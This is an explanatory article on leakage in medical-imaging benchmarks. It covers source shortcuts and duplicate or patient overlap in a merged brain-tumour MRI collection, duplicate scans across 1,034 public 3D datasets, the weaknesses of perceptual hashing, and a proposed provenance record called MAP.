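The comparison is also less damaging when the task is to name the tumour type. With four classes, file properties scored 0.652 and the best network scored 0.950. The networks must have learned a good deal that isn't in the file properties, although some of it may have been brightness, since adding brightness to the file properties raised their score to 0.830.

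In the networks' saliency maps, about 28% of the weight fell outside the brain, which Vangala and colleagues take as a sign of the shortcut. Asare tested the background's importance more directly by blacking out everything outside the brain, which lowered the accuracy of six other networks by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Those networks evidently didn't need the background, but they could still have used a source shortcut, because scanner contrast and noise also affect the brain itself.

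The 96 tumour images in the test set that Asare traced to Br35H are a better test, because a network that relied on an image's source would misclassify them. The six networks classified at least 99% of the healthy images correctly, so nearly all their errors on Br35H images must involve these tumours. Asare's figures imply that the networks classified only 58% to 66% of the Br35H tumours correctly, compared with at least 98% of the figshare tumours.

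A network that relied on an image's source would classify Br35H tumours as healthy brains. Swin-V2-S classified about 50 tumours in the test set as healthy, enough to account for all its errors on the Br35H tumours. But ViT-L/16 classified only about nine tumours in the test set as healthy, while misclassifying at least 33 of the 96 from Br35H. It mostly confused one tumour type with another, perhaps because these images are unusually hard or have wrong labels.

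### Copies of training images in the test set

Merging can also put copies of the same image in both the training and test sets, as happened with some COVID-19 collections. Vangala and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, measured the correlation between each pair, and counted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.98 as near-copies. They found that 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-copy in the training set, while the chest X-rays had none.

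Removing the 460 images raised average balanced accuracy across the nine networks by only 0.009, and the best network stayed at 0.950. Vangala and colleagues rightly warn that a stable score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound, since removing copies leaves the correlation between source and label in place.

A stable score doesn't show that the copies were harmless either. For ordinary accuracy,

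score on all images − score without copies = share of copies × (score on copies − score on the rest)

With a 28.8% share of copied images, a difference of −0.009 means that the networks scored about three points lower on those images than on the others, though this calculation is only approximate for balanced accuracy. If the copied images were harder, the networks could have memorised some of them and still scored no higher on them. The researchers tried to measure difficulty with two models that hadn't trained on these collections. BiomedCLIP, a model for biomedical images, scored 3.5 points higher on the copied images than on the rest, but the general-purpose CLIP scored 10.1 points lower, so it remains unclear whether the copied images are harder.

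Asare's results differ. With a looser definition of a near-copy, 569 test images (35.6%) had one in the training set. Asare removed these images and all test images from patients known to be in the training set, and the six networks' accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points, to between 90.3% and 91.7%. The error counts imply that removing only the images with near-copies would have lowered accuracy by about two points.

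Neither figure isolates the effect of having seen an image before, because removing images also changes the mix of sources. The patient rule excluded almost all the figshare images, which were among the easiest.

### Patients in both the training and test sets

An MRI scan produces many slices of the same brain, so two slices can come from one patient without being copies. The figshare collection has 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 of the merged collection's test images to figshare originals, which include patient numbers. For 192 of those 201 test images (95.5%), the training set contained another slice from the same patient. No one can calculate the rate for the other test images, because SARTAJ and Br35H have no patient numbers.

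Each patient in the figshare dataset has only one type of tumour, so each patient is in effect a very small source whose images all have the same label. A network that recognises a patient's anatomy can give the right answer without recognising the tumour.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of patient overlap by retraining networks on the figshare collection, in which they found no exact copies. They trained four networks with each patient's slices kept together, and again with slices divided without regard to patient, using the same number of images from each class. Balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when patients could appear in both the training and test sets. For ResNet50, it rose from 0.939 to 0.982. Retraining gives better evidence than removing test images after training, because it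 compares networks that could learn from the test patients with networks that couldn't.

But the two versions also tested each network on different slices. Li and Oluwadare therefore ran a second experiment with fixed test slices, replacing some training slices with slices from the test patients. A control group received the same number of slices, with the same tumour types, from other patients. In the four main comparisons, adding the test patients' slices raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.9 points more than adding the control slices did. Only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment can't separate the effects of anatomy, scanner and tumour position, all of which slices from one patient share.

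### External tests that are not independent

Vangala and colleagues also tested their networks on SARTAJ, one of the datasets used to build the merged collection. They first removed the 83% of SARTAJ's images that were already in the merged collection, which left 559. On the remaining images, average balanced accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.89 on the official test set, and the best network's score fell from 0.950 to 0.891.

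This is some evidence that the networks had learned about tumours, because if all of SARTAJ came from one source, recognising that source wouldn't help to separate its four classes. But SARTAJ contains at least some figshare images, so it isn't a single source. The networks had also trained on other SARTAJ images and could have learned patterns peculiar to that collection. Since SARTAJ contains mislabelled gliomas as well, it is a weak test of how the networks would perform at a new hospital.

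A dataset with a different name and stated origin can still contain many of the same images. Asare chose BDNeuro-MRI for an external test. Its 5,941 images supposedly came from a hospital in Bangladesh, but a check for duplicates found that 4,266 of them (72%) were near-copies of images in the merged Kaggle collection. Without this check, most of the external test would have repeated images from the training collection.

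On the remaining 1,675 images, the six networks' accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, although they had been within about one percentage point of each other on the official test. The least accurate, MedSigLIP-448, had done best on validation images from the merged collection. It misclassified about 324 of the 1,453 tumours as healthy, but no healthy brains as tumours. Its features also predicted an image's source more accurately than the other networks' features did. This is consistent with the network using source as a shortcut, but doesn't prove that it did.

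### Reuse among 1,034 datasets of 3D scans

In November 2026, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues reported in *Dataset Collections* on a much larger search for copies. They gathered 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans from 1,034 public datasets and found 118,487 pairs of duplicates. Removing the surplus copies would take out 40,635 scans, or 7.2% of the total. This is lower than the number of pairs because four copies of one scan make six pairs but only three surplus scans.

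The researchers drew a graph in which each point is a dataset and a line joins two datasets that share at least one scan. They counted the 782 datasets from OpenNeuro, a repository of brain-imaging studies, as a single dataset, which left 253 datasets in the graph. Of these, 136 shared scans with another dataset, and 107 of those belonged to a single connected group.

The same scans can pass through several datasets. LiTS, a collection of liver scans, was included in both CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 later included both. A developer who trained on AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and tested on CT-ORG would therefore be testing partly on training scans, though this isn't apparent from the datasets' names. LiTS also appears under another name in a collection of segmentation tasks.

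The lines in the graph don't show which dataset was copied from the other, or whether both were copied from a third. Finding out requires documentation from the people who made the datasets.

### Why image hashing misses copies

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one byte of a file completely changes its cryptographic hash, so these hashes find only exact copies. Kirchhoff and colleagues used a perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to similar images. They shrank each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and recorded whether each cell was brighter than the scan's median. They counted two scans as duplicates if at most 100 of the resulting 4,096 bits differed.

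The standard search found 56,051 pairs, fewer than half of the known duplicates. The other 62,436 came from searches adapted to particular datasets and from tracing known overlaps by hand. All of these methods may have missed some copies, so the total is a minimum.

To check the hash, the researchers examined 5,000 pairs by hand, each consisting of a scan and its closest match. Of the 1,000 pairs that the method had classified as duplicates, 989 were. Of the 4,000 it had classified as different, 974 were also duplicates, counting different reconstructions of one scan and images taken at different stages after a contrast injection. That share would be far lower among randomly chosen pairs, because most of those wouldn't resemble each other.

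Even slight cropping can stop the method from recognising a copy. When the researchers cut two voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) from every side of 883 CT scans, the method recognised only 8.7% of the cropped versions. Cropping moves the anatomy relative to the grid, which changes many of the bits. When the researchers limited the range of brightness instead, the method still recognised 96.2%.

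Still, for 875 of the 883 originals, the closest cropped scan was the one made from that original. A looser limit could therefore find many more copies, at least in a collection this small, but people would have to check for false matches. In the brain-tumour audit, Vangala and colleagues tried a common perceptual hash with a standard limit, and it flagged 93% of the test images in the chest X-ray collection, where their other checks found no copies.

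### Which claims about bias are measured

Kirchhoff and colleagues measured how many scans are duplicated, which datasets share them and how well their hash detects the duplicates. They also argue that merging datasets amplifies bias, makes models look more robust than they are and distorts studies of how performance grows with more data, but they base these claims on reasoning and earlier research rather than their own measurements. They didn't train diagnostic networks on the merged scans or compare labels across sources, so the study doesn't show how common correlations between source and label are.

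Duplicates can strengthen or weaken a correlation between hospital and disease, depending on which images are repeated. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 images, of which 400 from A and 100 from B show disease. If a developer accidentally includes all of A's images twice, A's prevalence stays at 40%. If only A's diseased images are repeated, A's prevalence rises to 57%, further from B's 10%. If only B's diseased images are repeated, B's prevalence rises to 18% and the correlation weakens.

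Li and Oluwadare's retraining experiments provide more direct evidence that overlap inflates test scores, although they used individual brain slices and patient overlap instead of copied 3D scans.

### A provenance record

Because comparing images can't recover a dataset's full history, Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a short, machine-readable record called MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance). A dataset's makers would list its source datasets, how much of each they reused and how they processed the images. They would also state how they checked for duplicates and which overlaps they know about. If two datasets had these records, a developer could see their shared sources before merging them.

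A website accompanying the study lets developers create these records. They can also hash scans on their own computers and compare the results with about 526,000 reference hashes, without uploading the scans.

MAP would make overlaps easier to find, but it isn't detailed enough to reveal a source-label correlation. It could list figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H as the sources of the brain-tumour collection, but it has no dedicated field for how many images of each class came from each source. A developer would need those counts to notice that most healthy images came from Br35H.

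Kirchhoff and colleagues say that MAP could include identifiers for individual cases where these exist. Many public datasets no longer have them because their makers removed them to protect patients' privacy or lost them when converting files. MAP also relies on what the makers know, and "unknown" is a valid answer in several fields. The source of every image is easiest to record when the files are merged, because whoever merges them usually still knows which dataset each one came from.
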